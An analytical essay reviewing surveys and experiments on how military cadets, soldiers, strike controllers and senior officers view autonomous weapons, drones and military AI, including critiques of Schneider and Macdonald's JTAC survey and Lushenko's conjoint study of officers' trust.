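These differences may reflect what each service does. An Army lieutenant may lead a platoon through a town with a robot a few metres away, while a naval officer is more likely to encounter an automatic weapon fixed to a ship. Army cadets were also more likely than the others to rate safety and accuracy as important. However, Galliott and Wyatt are cautious about explanations from service culture because the cadets had so far trained mostly together. Different sorts of people may also apply to each service. Some of the gaps may be due to chance, as the survey included only around 180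 midshipmen and 270 Air Force cadets, too few to draw firm conclusions from an eight-point difference between them.

### What the cadets said mattered

The cadets then rated how much ten possible benefits and thirteen possible risks influenced their views on deploying with autonomous systems. The table shows the share who rated each item "important", leaving out some items in the middle.

| Item | Rated important (%) |
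|---|---|
| **Benefits** | |
| Less harm to Australian forces, to allies and to civilians (three items) | 83–89 |
| New jobs and skills | 33.6 |
| Lower costs | 26.5 |
| Less harm to enemy combatants | under 12 |
| **Risks** | |
| Accuracy of targeting and identification | over 86 |
| Safety | 83 |
| Loss of human control | 75.5 |
| Unclear accountability | 59.4 |
| Weaker command authority | 53.8 |
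| Weaker unit cohesion | 45.4 |

Galliott and Wyatt had expected cadets to care about cost, which defence planners often give as a reason to buy unmanned systems, but the cadets mostly did not. Junior officers do not pay for the robots, so a recruiting talk about savings is unlikely to persuade them.

Galliott and Wyatt call the rating for enemy combatants a "warning sign" and recommend more ethics training. They may be reading too much into it. The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants, and few people would choose a weapon because it harms the enemy less. But the law also protects enemies who are wounded or trying to surrender, and it would be worrying if a cadet dismissed harm to them. The item covered all enemy combatants together, so the ratings could reflect either an ordinary view of what weapons are for or indifference to enemies the law protects.

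When rating risks, cadets gave most weight to whether the machine would hit the right target and stay under control, and less to who would answer for a mistake. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that more of them feared a robot "going rogue" than worried about military accountability, which officers have to think about anyway. More cadets rated a possible conflict with their service's values as unimportant or somewhat unimportant (about 18%) than any other risk, and about 12% said the same of psychological harm. These concerns look more like doubts that the machine will work than a belief that it is wrong for any machine to kill. Better engineering could in principle reduce such doubts.

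Galliott and Wyatt call safety, accuracy and reliability the most influential factors in willingness to deploy, but their evidence is that cadets rated these factors highly, and people do not always know what motivates them. They do not show that the cadets who worried most about safety were the ones who refused. Since 83% rated safety important and only about 47% were unwilling to deploy with the self-directed robot, at least a third of all cadets thought safety important without being unwilling to deploy with even that robot. The Canberra Times went further and reported that 80% of the trainees gave safety as the "main reason", although rating a risk as important is not the same as naming it as one's main reason for refusing.

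In a companion paper on design, Galliott and Wyatt found that these young officers would be deterred less by difficulty of use than by doubts about whether the machine made decisions reliably and transparently and whether its supervisors could monitor it meaningfully. The features they asked about included a description of the robot's planned actions, confirmation that it had understood a command, and its level of confidence in its decisions.

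### When a description is more alarming than the machine

Twenty-seven cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the remote-controlled robot, and 49 with the part-automated one. Galliott and Wyatt find this odd because those descriptions fit equipment that the Australian forces or their allies already use. Their examples are the remotely operated gun turret on the Bushmaster, an Australian armoured vehicle, and the Reaper, which can navigate by itself while people control its weapons. They doubt that any of these cadets would refuse to join a unit with a Bushmaster. They think the idea of a "robot" that uses lethal force puts people off even when the hardware does not.

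They may well be right, but they did not test it. Every cadet read the same descriptions, so no group read about a "remotely operated turret" instead of a robot. In a survey of 800 people, a few will misread a question or tick the wrong box, and 27 people is not many. Some cadets may also have had a reasonable practical objection, because a robot that needs an operator for *every* function takes up a soldier's whole attention, possibly under fire.

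Wording could have a larger effect for the area-limited robot, which about a third of cadets were unwilling to deploy with. The Phalanx, the automatic gun that protects ships from missiles, fits much of the robot's description, and many of the reluctant cadets would presumably sail on a ship that carries one. They may have pictured a machine that shoots at people in a street, because the description didn't specify a target. If so, their reluctance came from that omission rather than from the word "robot".

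Other surveys suggest that wording matters but do not measure how much. Opposition among American civilians fell sharply when Michael Horowitz told them that the weapons would protect US soldiers and work better than the alternatives. In the survey by Moshkina and Arkin, respondents with military experience were less accepting when a question mentioned taking human life. Averaged over several situations, 79% accepted using a soldier, 70% a robot under a soldier's control and 44% an autonomous robot. Those figures are 8 to 11 percentage points below the averages for the questions about roles, which did not mention killing. Moshkina and Arkin suggest the wording as one possible reason, but the situations also included covert operations, which respondents liked less than open warfare, so wording does not explain the whole gap.

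Researchers could easily run a better-controlled test by describing the same machine to half of a group of cadets as a robot and to the other half by its ordinary name, then comparing the answers.

*Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, a later book chapter by Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, uses the same Australian data to argue more optimistically that the cadets are open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions". This is compatible with the earlier article's numbers, though the tone differs. The cadets were more comfortable with remote-controlled robots than with self-directed ones, so their overall attitude can seem favourable or reluctant depending on which result a writer emphasizes. The chapter adds that armed forces increasingly treat service more as an occupation and less as a calling, partly to attract technologically skilled recruits. It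 also warns of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave hard decisions to machines get worse at making them.

### What American soldiers wanted armed robots to do

The US Army's armaments centre at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey asked soldiers more practical questions. The survey, by Mezzacappa and colleagues, consisted of four questionnaires and found views ranging from outright refusal to full acceptance of lethal autonomous weapons. Eighty-eight people wrote answers to open questions about fully autonomous lethal weapons, and 140 rated statements about battlefield robots in general. Only 22 and 10 people completed the other two questionnaires, on how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output. The researchers collected the answers online and at Army exercises between December 2023 and September 2024.

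*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a conference presentation of the results, lists what the soldiers wanted these weapons to do: reconnaissance, carrying loads, evacuating casualties, clearing routes, giving covering fire, and going ahead of the unit to make first contact with the enemy. The last role is hard to reconcile with the idea that soldiers want robots for support and humans for attack. First contact is one of the most dangerous moments of an advance, and the soldiers seem to have reasoned about it as people do about mines, that it is better to lose a machine than a person. They stressed that the weapons should support soldiers and not replace them, though an armed robot at the front of an advance counts as support only in a broad sense.

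Participants set conditions for deploying with armed robots. Most wanted the weapons held at company level (usually 100 to 200 soldiers) or higher, so that experienced leaders could oversee them and lend them to smaller units. One piece of advice to the engineers was "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me", and participants asked for kill switches, emergency stops and a display of the weapon's status. They preferred joysticks to voice commands, which they expected to fail in the noise of battle.

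The soldiers expected autonomous weapons to reduce their workload, yet some indicated that they would have to stay close to the machine and watch it carefully. The soldiers wanted control over its use of lethal force without that control becoming a burden. Engineers may struggle to deliver both, because watching a robot leaves a soldier little attention for anything else.

The accuracy that soldiers demanded also varied with the question. In written answers, they required 90% accuracy or higher for telling friend from foe, but when asked how confident an AI would have to be before they took action, they gave an average answer between 70% and 80%. These answers may not conflict, because the confidence questions covered several stages of an attack and included vehicles and four-legged robots as targets, and acting on a probable detection is less serious than firing at a person. Mezzacappa and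 colleagues advise caution about the thresholds because there were so few respondents.

Respondents most often asked for robots that were simple and reliable and did not slow the unit down. Ease of use mattered less to the Australian cadets, possibly because they were imagining the equipment, whereas many of the Americans had just come from exercises with real equipment. People who have used robots in the field are likely to have opinions about practical matters such as carrying batteries.

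Mezzacappa and colleagues acknowledge that their survey questions should have been simpler and should have distinguished more clearly between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. This limits what anyone can conclude from the answers. A soldier who wanted a "fully autonomous" weapon to lead the advance while she held a kill switch may have accepted a machine that chooses its own targets, or she may have been thinking of a robot that drives itself but waits for permission to shoot.

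### Trainees, imagined robots and the year 2019

Most of the Australian cadets had never commanded a unit, and none had served with the robots they were asked about. Soldiers seldom choose what they deploy with. A cadet who said she was unwilling might well go when ordered and keep her distance from the robot, so the survey measures preferences, not whether cadets would refuse to deploy. Galliott and Wyatt propose repeating the work with sergeants and other long-serving soldiers, who would advise these future officers in combat. Their answers could differ considerably from the cadets'.

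Experiments can get closer to behaviour than surveys do, although so far they have tested milder forms of AI. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, put participants in simulated battlefield scenes where they decided whether to shoot. In some scenes, software labelled objects as people, vehicles or buildings. The labels made no significant difference to decisions in fairly simple situations. People may therefore react less to military AI in practice than opinion surveys suggest, but the participants always made the decision to fire themselves, and the area-limited robot would take that decision away from them.

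Galliott and Wyatt recommend including robots in officer training to build trust and correct misconceptions. This is sensible, but a single survey cannot show that familiarity raises willingness to deploy with robots. Government Executive reports that Daniel Yurkovich, a US Marine Corps major, suggested that marines train their robots' software in a video game before taking the robots into the field. His experiment on the subject was inconclusive.

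Familiarity may also make soldiers less willing to depend on armed robots and drones, and reasonably so if the equipment fails. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events at which 114 soldiers discussed, watched or used these systems. At a live-fire event, the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. An armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, so only four of the six soldiers assigned to it could adjust its sights and finish a round of practice.

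Galliott and Wyatt argue that their results could help estimate attitudes in similar forces, such as those of Australia's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). However, similar equipment and doctrine do not guarantee similar opinions. The general direction of the results seems to hold elsewhere, though the exact percentages may not. In the experiment by Verdiesen and colleagues, Dutch defence employees were also more anxious about autonomous weapons than about human-operated drones. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* adds that research on Australian and Korean soldiers has been more descriptive than experimental, and so cannot establish which features of a machine cause soldiers to trust it.

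The date of the cadets' survey may matter most, because they answered three years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when few soldiers anywhere had seen an armed ground robot in use. Australia has since committed more than $10 billion to uncrewed and autonomous systems, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*. Footage from Ukraine could have moved opinion either way, since it shows both robots taking positions without risking infantry and drones hunting soldiers. The American soldiers answered after nearly two years or more of that war and still disagreed widely. Their survey used different questions and gives no overall percentage who would deploy, so it cannot show whether opinion has shifted since 2019.

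## Preference for manned aircraft when troops are under fire

In 2014 and early 2015 two political scientists, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, asked several hundred American joint terminal attack controllers (JTACs) and observers whether they would rather have a manned or an unmanned aircraft supporting them. Most chose the manned one, and nearly all did when the enemy was close. Unlike the Australian cadets, who were judging robots they had never seen, the JTACs were judging armed drones that existed, and some had directed strikes from them. Drone crews and a former controller disputed the study soon after its main results reached a general audience, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes the evidence for a trust gap as "contested".

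The armed drones these respondents knew were mainly Predators and Reapers, both remotely piloted. A person made the decision to kill whether the aircraft was manned or unmanned, so a belief that machines should not make that decision cannot explain the preference.

### The survey and its scenarios

Schneider and Macdonald (2016, *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*) found their respondents by visiting bases across the United States, including Camp Pendleton, Nellis Air Force Base and Fort Bragg, and by contacting veterans' groups and JTAC social media sites. They also surveyed members of the special operations community. The respondents came from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, and included both JTACs and joint fires observers, who help to locate targets but are not certified to clear an aircraft to attack. The 2016 article reports about 500 surveys and interviews, while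 a later one reports about 450 people, possibly because some people did both.

The survey asked respondents to choose between manned and unmanned aircraft in scenarios that varied the risk to aircrew, ground troops, the mission and civilians. In one scenario the enemy had surface-to-air missiles. Another was "danger close", the military term for a strike so near friendly troops that it could well injure them. Respondents could also express no preference, and they had space to explain their answers.

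Schneider and Macdonald published their main results in "Why Troops Don't Trust Drones" (*Foreign Affairs*, December 2017). Almost 90% of respondents preferred manned aircraft when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high. Anderson, Blair and colleagues quote this figure in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (2018) in order to dispute it. The preference was weaker, at 63%, when both the aircrew and the ground troops faced high risk, according to *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018). Both critiques came before the full academic article, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, so they were responses to the magazine article and, in the case of Anderson and colleagues, to a short rebuttal as well.

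The gap between 90% and 63% suggests that many controllers considered the risk to the pilot's life. A drone removes that risk, which may have changed the answer for perhaps a quarter of the respondents. The scenarios could also have differed in other ways, so the danger to the aircrew may not explain the whole gap.

### The "warm fuzzy" and the pilot in danger

Schneider and Macdonald report that the controllers wanted a "warm fuzzy", or reassurance about whoever was overhead. They wanted a pilot with "skin in the game", who flew low enough to be in danger. This is again a demand for shared risk, but from people with a practical interest in it.

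A pilot's danger does not obviously help the troops below. Askonas and Howard quote an interview in which a JTAC said that frightened aircrews stay away, while those who believe they can manage the job give all the help they can. They see this as a reason to prefer drones, since a remote crew can ignore the danger to its aircraft and stay, and they seem to be right. The JTAC might answer that a pilot who comes despite the danger has proved her commitment, while a Reaper crew has no way to prove its own, but commitment does not ensure that the bomb lands where the controller needs it.

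The same survey suggests that the danger to the pilot was only part of what reassured respondents. They wrote in the names of particular aircraft more than 100 times, unprompted. Of these answers, 48% named the A-10, a slow jet with a very large gun that the Air Force uses mainly to support ground troops. Another 13% named the AC-130 gunship, which has a similar job. Only 9% named the F-16 and 1% the F-15, fast jets that also fight other aircraft. All four have pilots on board, so that alone was evidently not enough to make an aircraft a favourite. One JTAC wanted a pilot "trained just for CAS" (close air support, meaning air attacks near friendly troops) and said that the pilot mattered more than the aircraft.

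Some of the preference for manned aircraft may therefore have been a preference for specialists. Remote crews could also specialise in close air support, which would give controllers less reason to object to them. But the write-in answers are weak evidence, because 48% of a hundred or so is only about fifty answers from a sample of several hundred people, and people who wrote in an aircraft's name probably felt more strongly than the rest.

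Askonas and Howard think the "warm fuzzy" is a trained instinct for judging the competence of a crew that a controller may know only as a voice on the radio. They do not consider it an emotion. Schneider and Macdonald call the responses emotional, but add that they are not irrational and help people make decisions in combat. The two sides disagree less here than the tone of their articles suggests.

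A simpler explanation is that drones were worse at the job. In *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, its analyst Paul Scharre points to the "soda straw" problem. A drone's crew sees sharp video of a small area but not what surrounds it, whereas a pilot can look out of the cockpit. The narrow view can be dangerous when friendly and enemy troops are close together. Schneider and Macdonald had also raised this but concluded that "building better drones will not solve this problem". Scharre argues instead that better drones could meet many of the controllers' concerns.

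Schneider and Macdonald's best evidence against a purely technical explanation comes from interviews in which they asked JTACs whether they would rather have support from ten remotely piloted A-10s or one manned A-10. The JTACs chose the manned aircraft. A lack of firepower can't explain that answer, because the ten aircraft would carry ten times the weapons. The narrow "soda straw" view through a drone's cameras still could, since the pilot of a remotely piloted A-10 would presumably also rely on video. Askonas and Howard object that the JTACs may have answered out of attachment to a familiar aircraft, and that a cavalryman in 1913 might have preferred one horse to ten horseless carriages. To separate the effect of the pilot's location from that of the pilot's view, the researchers would have had to tell the JTACs that the remote pilot could see everything a pilot in the cockpit could.

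The controllers also feared friendly fire from drones. Askonas and Howard answer that American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had suffered only one documented friendly-fire incident involving an unmanned aircraft, compared with dozens involving manned ones. They acknowledge that there were many more manned aircraft. It is impossible to tell from these counts which type was safer without knowing how many strikes each made close to friendly troops.

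### Confidence, trust and preference

*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018), a reply to Askonas and Howard, defines trust as simply the willingness to use an unmanned aircraft to complete a mission. Confidence is again the belief that the machine can do the job. A controller can be confident in a drone without trusting it, as Corporal Dunn was with her armed robot. Macdonald and Schneider could not find how much confidence is needed to produce trust, but they suggest that controllers' confidence in drones may not yet be high enough.

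The distinction is useful, but the survey's main question measured preference, which is neither of these things. A controller who prefers an A-10 may still be willing to use a Reaper, just as most people would rather have a specialist check a worrying mole but would still let a general practitioner do it. The 90% figure therefore does not show that 90% of respondents distrusted drones, even by Macdonald and Schneider's own definition, and the *Foreign Affairs* title overstated the result.

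Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that JTACs were plainly willing to use Predators and Reapers, since they had often used them in combat. They accept that a "lesser claim", that JTACs prefer traditional aircraft, is worth exploring. The survey tested this lesser claim, which could still matter a good deal to an air force deciding what to buy.

### Does experience change the preference?

Howard had directed both manned and unmanned aircraft in Iraq as a Marine JTAC. He and Askonas suspected that most of the respondents had little experience with drones. Before about 2010, they write, there were too few armed drones outside special operations for most controllers to have worked with one, and Marine Corps aviation still had no armed drones in January 2018. If inexperience explains the preference, controllers who have worked more with drones should view them more favorably.

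Macdonald and Schneider checked this in several ways.

| Respondents compared by | Difference in preference |
|---|---|
| Service in Iraq or Afghanistan | No significant link |
| Having controlled an armed drone in combat | No significant difference |
| Above-average share of strikes controlled with drones | Slightly more preference for drones (p = .308) |
| Above-average contact with remote crews | Twice as many preferred drones, and twice as many had no preference (p = .1146) |

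On average, respondents said that 20% of the strikes they had controlled involved unmanned aircraft, which suggests that the group as a whole had more than minimal experience with them. The average does not show how that experience was distributed. Every respondent might have used drones for a fifth of their strikes, or a fifth of the respondents might have used only drones while the others had never worked with one.

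Contact with the crews was rarer. Respondents had met the crew of a manned aircraft face to face before 12% of strikes, and a remote crew before 6%. They had spoken by telephone to the crew of a manned aircraft before 30%, and to a remote crew before 13%.

Neither p-value in the table is below 5%, the level at which researchers conventionally call a result significant. If controlling more drone strikes made no difference to what controllers prefer, about 31% of random samples would still show a gap at least as large as the one observed (p = .308). For contact with crews, the figure is about 11%.

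This does not show that experience has no effect, because a real effect, even one large enough for an air force to care about, can fail to reach significance when one of the groups being compared is small. For example, 8% of controllers with little contact might prefer drones, compared with 16% of those with a lot. If the second group had only 50 members, 16% would be eight people, and the whole difference would depend on how four of them answered.

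The results also don't show that experience increases trust. Macdonald and Schneider suggest that more experience "could increase trust", which is a reasonable hypothesis, but p = .308 is very weak support for it. They call the result for contact "almost significant", and it deserves a larger follow-up study. The two results aren't independent evidence, since controllers who direct more drone strikes probably talk to more drone crews.

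Even a significant result would not have established the cause. Controllers who already liked drones may have made more effort to telephone the crews. Special operations controllers had the most experience with drones, and they may differ from other controllers in training and temperament. Macdonald and Schneider did not ask respondents whether they belonged to special operations units, because of security concerns in that community. Anderson and colleagues find this strange, given that the survey should have been anonymous. Without that information, nobody can use the data to check whether the most experienced group thought differently.

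If one controller in ten preferred drones or was indifferent in the danger-close scenario, doubling that share would still leave 80% who wanted a manned aircraft. Askonas and Howard's prediction that familiarity and better training will alleviate the trust problem goes well beyond these results.

### Who answered, and when

Anderson and colleagues made most of the criticisms of the sample in April 2018, two months after Macdonald and Schneider's rebuttal. Some of the replies below are therefore ones a defender of the study could give, but Macdonald and Schneider did not give them in that exchange.

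Joint fires observers cannot direct close air support, and Anderson and colleagues compare including them to counting unlicensed cyclists in a survey about motorcycle helmets. The criticism is fair if the aim is to learn how controllers choose aircraft. But an observer may be right beside the controller, where a stray bomb could kill them both, so observers' answers are good evidence of what troops under fire want overhead. Separate results for the two groups would show whether including the observers changed the findings.

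The critics also found a conflict of interest. Schneider and Macdonald had chosen ground controllers rather than pilots because a controller's career does not depend on either kind of aircraft. But roughly half of Marine JTACs are forward air controllers, who are aircrew from manned aircraft and could well favour their own profession. These Marines cannot account for the answers from the other three services, however, and Macdonald and Schneider report finding the preference "across many demographics". Recalculating without the aviators would show how much they affect the result.

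Professional interest affects the critics too. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* has nine writers, including several Predator, Reaper and Gray Eagle pilots, whose work the study seemed to disparage. Schneider is a former Air Force intelligence officer whose husband flew F-16s, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Spotlight on Professor Jacquelyn Schneider*. These ties are a reason to hesitate before accepting either side's claim to know from personal acquaintance what controllers "really" think, though they don't make anybody's argument wrong.

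Snowball sampling is a more serious weakness. Researchers who use it ask respondents to suggest further respondents, who are often friends or colleagues with similar opinions. Macdonald and Schneider acknowledge using it. They started from several bases and online groups, which would have made it harder for one circle of friends to dominate, but the sample was still not random. So it would be unwise to conclude that close to 90% of *all* American controllers held this view in 2014. A bias of ten or fifteen points would still leave a large majority, though. The contrast between scenarios is also less vulnerable than either percentage, because both percentages come from the same pool of people.

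Anderson and colleagues also note, correctly, that the tests of experience assume random sampling, which is another reason to treat both p-values as rough guides. They call for logistic regression, which can account for several respondent characteristics at once. But regression would not make a snowball sample random, and it could not adjust for membership of special operations units because the survey did not record it.

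Macdonald and Schneider concede that the data were old and describe the survey as a "snapshot". They finished it in early 2015, only months into the air campaign against Islamic State, in which drone crews did much of their most demanding work alongside ground troops. Anderson and colleagues compare the survey to a 1940 survey about aircraft carriers published in 1944. They also give reasons why earlier doubts might have been justified, including that Predator crews had received less than 4% as much training time per flight hour as fighter crews since 2001. A drone pilot told Askonas and Howard that the Predator of 2007 was as different from the Reaper of 2017 as the first Air Force jet fighter was from an F-16.

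Schneider and Macdonald's survey is now more than eleven years old, and drones have changed a great deal since. Better aircraft and crews may well have changed controllers' minds, but the critics did not measure whether they had. The critics offered to repeat the survey with JTAC instructors and weapons officers, an experienced but atypical group. Schneider and Macdonald continued their research with colleagues under a $1 million Defense Department grant and published a book on unmanned systems in 2025.

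### Human crews treated as machines

Both groups of critics complain that Schneider and Macdonald wrote about drones as though nobody were flying them. The *Foreign Affairs* article doubted that "a remotely operated machine" could make the same gut decisions as a human, but a human makes the decisions for a Reaper too. Anderson and colleagues argue that, whether the aircraft is manned or unmanned, the JTAC talks to a person who uses a machine to do what the JTAC wants. On this view, the study was about two kinds of relationship between people and showed little about trust between humans and machines.

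Macdonald and Schneider reply that they knew people fly these aircraft and were studying perceptions. Some of their interviewees described drone crews as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional connection to the troops. Askonas and Howard call this a stereotype and point out that drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress and depression at least as often as other pilots. Askonas and Howard may be right about the pilots, but a false stereotype can still influence which aircraft a controller asks for.

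The critics' objection does mean that the study cannot predict how controllers would respond to aircraft flown by software, or how fighter pilots will respond to drone wingmen. Anderson and colleagues add that every armed drone the respondents could have had in mind belonged to one family of designs, so the survey is weak evidence even about remotely piloted aircraft in general.

Unmanned aircraft also have human crews, so controllers who preferred manned aircraft must have had another reason, such as the risk the pilot shares with the troops, the view from the cockpit, the weapons or familiarity. The survey did not measure how much each contributed.

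Askonas and Howard also accuse Schneider and Macdonald of asking pilots to risk their lives "solely to inspire confidence in troops on the ground". Macdonald and Schneider deny recommending this, but they had urged policymakers to reconsider their commitment to an unmanned future, and keeping more manned aircraft would expose more pilots to danger. Whether that risk is worthwhile depends on whether controllers' confidence has practical effects. A controller's platoon may suffer casualties if she hesitates for two minutes because she doubts the drone, but if she acts just as quickly despite feeling less comfortable, it is much harder to justify putting a pilot at risk.

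### What controllers used

The critics' other main argument is that combat records contradict the survey. Defense News' *In the fight against ISIS Predators and Reapers prove close air support* reports that crews of the 432nd Wing, the Air Force's main Predator and Reaper unit, used about 500 munitions in 2013 and more than 3,000 in 2016. This increase would have been very unlikely if controllers had refused to work with drones.

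Yet Anderson and colleagues also give figures that seem to favour Schneider and Macdonald. Predators and Reapers flew a third of the Air Force's sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in the Central Command region, which includes Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. They made only about 7% of the strikes in 2015 and 9% in 2016. Dividing each group's share of strikes by its share of sorties gives a rough comparison for 2015:

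Drones: 7 ÷ 33.3 ≈ 0.21

Manned aircraft: 93 ÷ 66.7 ≈ 1.40

Manned aircraft therefore made about 6.6 times as many strikes per sortie as drones. The same calculation for 2016 gives about 5.1 times as many. If some of the manned sorties were by tankers or transport aircraft, which drop no bombs, the gap between drones and fighters was even wider.

Other records show smaller gaps because they count flights that included an attack, not the number of attacks. In the campaign against Islamic State, drones hit targets on 17% of their sorties, according to Air Force Times' *ISIS kill missions 1 in 5 drone flights includes a missile strike* (2016). U.S. Air Forces Central Command's *Combined Forces Air Component Commander 2010-2015 Airpower Statistics* shows that coalition aircraft released a weapon on 9,908 (about 47%) of the 21,113 sorties they flew in 2015 for close air support, escort and interdiction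 (attacks on targets further from friendly troops).

British figures are similar. *Unarmed and Dangerous* (Holland Michel, 2020) reports 398 strikes in 2,423 Reaper missions over Iraq and Syria between October 2014 and December 2018, or about 16%. Manned British jets struck on 1,238 of 2,979 missions, or about 42% (Holland Michel gives 43.1%).

| Comparison | Drones | Manned aircraft | Manned ÷ drones |
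|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force share of strikes ÷ share of sorties, 2015 | 0.21 | 1.40 | 6.6 |
| The same, 2016 | 0.27 | 1.37 | 5.1 |
| Sorties with an attack, campaign against Islamic State | 17% | about 47%* | 2.8 |
| British missions with a strike, Iraq and Syria | 16% | 42% | 2.5 |

*Coalition sorties for close air support, escort and interdiction in 2015, which may not all have been manned.

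Drones flew different missions from manned aircraft, so their low rate of weapons release does not show that controllers were turning them away. A Reaper may spend most of a day watching a house to learn who lives there, and can complete that mission without firing. A commander who sends a fighter to attack a known position expects it to release a weapon. Predators and Reapers watched more than two targets per sortie on average, by Holland Michel's account, and between 2014 and 2016 they released about 17 weapons per hundred sorties.

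The aircraft also carry different weapons. The heaviest bomb on an American drone weighed 500 pounds, while manned aircraft could carry laser-guided bombs of up to 5,000 pounds. A controller who needs to bring down a large building will choose a fighter, even if she likes Reapers. She will choose a Reaper if the enemy is 30 metres from friendly troops, because a fighter's smallest guided bomb may kill both. Anderson and colleagues compare the Reaper, with its small Hellfire missiles, to a sniper rifle.

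The choice of aircraft also depends on availability. Drones' share of the weapons that the Air Force used in Afghanistan rose from 5% in 2011 to 56% in 2015, according to Reuters figures in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Japan Times' *Afghan drone war data show unmanned flights dominate air campaign* (2016) notes that 2015 was the first year in which drones fired more weapons there than conventional warplanes did. The United States had been withdrawing forces from Afghanistan while sending more fighters against Islamic State. Shares of strikes are much more likely to reflect which aircraft were available than which ones American controllers preferred. Otherwise, controllers would have favoured drones in Afghanistan and manned aircraft in Iraq and Syria in the same year.

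Drones' share of strikes rose slightly, from 7% to 9%, as more fighter aircraft arrived. Anderson and colleagues argue that it should have levelled off or fallen if troops had merely tolerated drones. But they also attribute much of the demand for drones to a shift towards fighting in cities, where small missiles and long surveillance are especially useful. A controller could still prefer manned aircraft for most jobs but call for more drones as the jobs changed.

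Strike counts also leave out much of what drones contribute. Anderson and colleagues report that Predators and Reapers had some part in 50,301 of 61,723 attacks, or 81%, often by finding the enemy for another aircraft. In more than 1,500 cases the drone's crew "buddy lased", pointing a laser at the target to guide a weapon from another aircraft. The controller used both kinds of aircraft together, an option that the survey's choice between manned and unmanned did not allow for. However, most of this cooperation is compatible with the view that drones should scout and manned aircraft should attack.

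The fighting in Sirte, a Libyan city that Islamic State held until 2016, is better evidence for the critics. Reapers made more than 60% of the 495 strikes there, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, although Marine Corps jets and attack helicopters also took part. Anderson and colleagues report that over 70% of the Reaper strikes were danger close, some within 25 metres of friendly forces. In Manbij, Syria, drones made about 40% of the coalition's strikes. Almost 90% of Schneider and Macdonald's respondents had preferred a manned aircraft in such conditions.

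The people who chose the aircraft at Sirte may not have been in danger themselves. The troops on the ground were mainly Libyan, and American special operations forces helped to coordinate the strikes from operations centres. The survey, by contrast, asked controllers about situations that threatened their own side's troops, possibly including themselves. Special operations forces also had the most experience with drones, so their choices may be a poor guide to what an ordinary Army or Marine controller would choose.

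Mission logs could provide a fairer test if they recorded which other aircraft were overhead, and how they were armed, each time a controller under fire chose an aircraft. Researchers could then look only at the occasions when a drone and a manned aircraft were both available and able to do the job.

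## Trust, support and reliance among officers and cadets

Schneider and Macdonald surveyed strike controllers about a choice between two kinds of human crew. In newer experiments, researchers ask officers and cadets about artificial intelligence that finds targets, advises commanders or acts by itself. These experiments also make it easier to separate support for adopting a system, trust in it, and reliance on its advice when making decisions. Two groups can report nearly the same trust in AI but differ a good deal in how often they follow its mistaken advice.

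*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports one of two experiments Lushenko ran in October 2023 with officers attending the US Army War College in Pennsylvania and the Naval War College in Rhode Island. Lushenko is an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College. Most respondents were aged 36 to 55, and the services will draw future generals and admirals from among them.

### How the conjoint experiment worked

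Lushenko wanted to know which features of a military AI system raise or lower officers' trust in it. If asked directly, hardly anyone will say that precision or safety doesn't matter. The Australian cadets, for example, rated most such things as important. In a conjoint experiment, people instead judge whole systems whose features the researcher has combined at random, and the researcher then works out which features affected their answers.

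Lushenko's officers read about a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. They then saw nine versions of the technology, one at a time. Each version had nine features. These two are invented, but they use the kinds of features that the officers saw:

| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Aircraft | Ground vehicle |
| Purpose | Strikes | Intelligence collection |
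| Precision | Maximum | Moderate |
| Control | Fully autonomous | Shared by human and machine |
| Civilian deaths | 0–2 | 20–22 |
| Soldiers saved | 200–220 | 0–2 |
| Contribution to the mission | High | Medium |
| Regulation | None | International |
| Also used by | China | France |

An officer might rate her trust in System A as 3 and in System B as 4, on a scale from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). These ratings do not show why she trusts B more, because the systems differ in every respect. But across hundreds of random combinations of features, the fully autonomous systems will be, on average, about as precise, deadly and well regulated as those with shared control. If their average trust ratings still differ, autonomy is probably the reason.

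A marginal mean is the average rating of all the systems that share a particular feature. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so that a 3 becomes 0.5 and a 4 becomes 0.75. The marginal mean was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those with shared control. The 0.59 means that the average rating was a little above the midpoint, not that 59% of officers trusted autonomous systems. The gap of 0.09 is about a third of a point on the original scale.

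### What raised and lowered trust

The table shows some of the larger differences. Figures marked "about" are calculations from the effects that Lushenko reports.

| Feature | Less trusted | More trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Most: 0.47 | Fewest: about 0.78 |
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Control | Fully autonomous: 0.59 | Shared: 0.68 |
| Regulation | None: about 0.58 | International: 0.67 |
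| Purpose | Strikes: about 0.61 | Intelligence collection: 0.68 |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium: about 0.62 | High: 0.67 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, more than three times that of autonomy. But the size of an effect depends on how far apart the researcher sets the options, and some options involved more than a thousand civilian deaths. If the worst option had been ten deaths, the effect would presumably have been much smaller, so the ratio doesn't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about human control.

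The officers trusted systems with shared control most, manually operated systems less, and fully autonomous systems least. Trust also depended on purpose, falling by 0.12 when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. One officer, worried about both responsibility and accuracy, wanted precision above 95% in any strike system "without a human to hold accountable".

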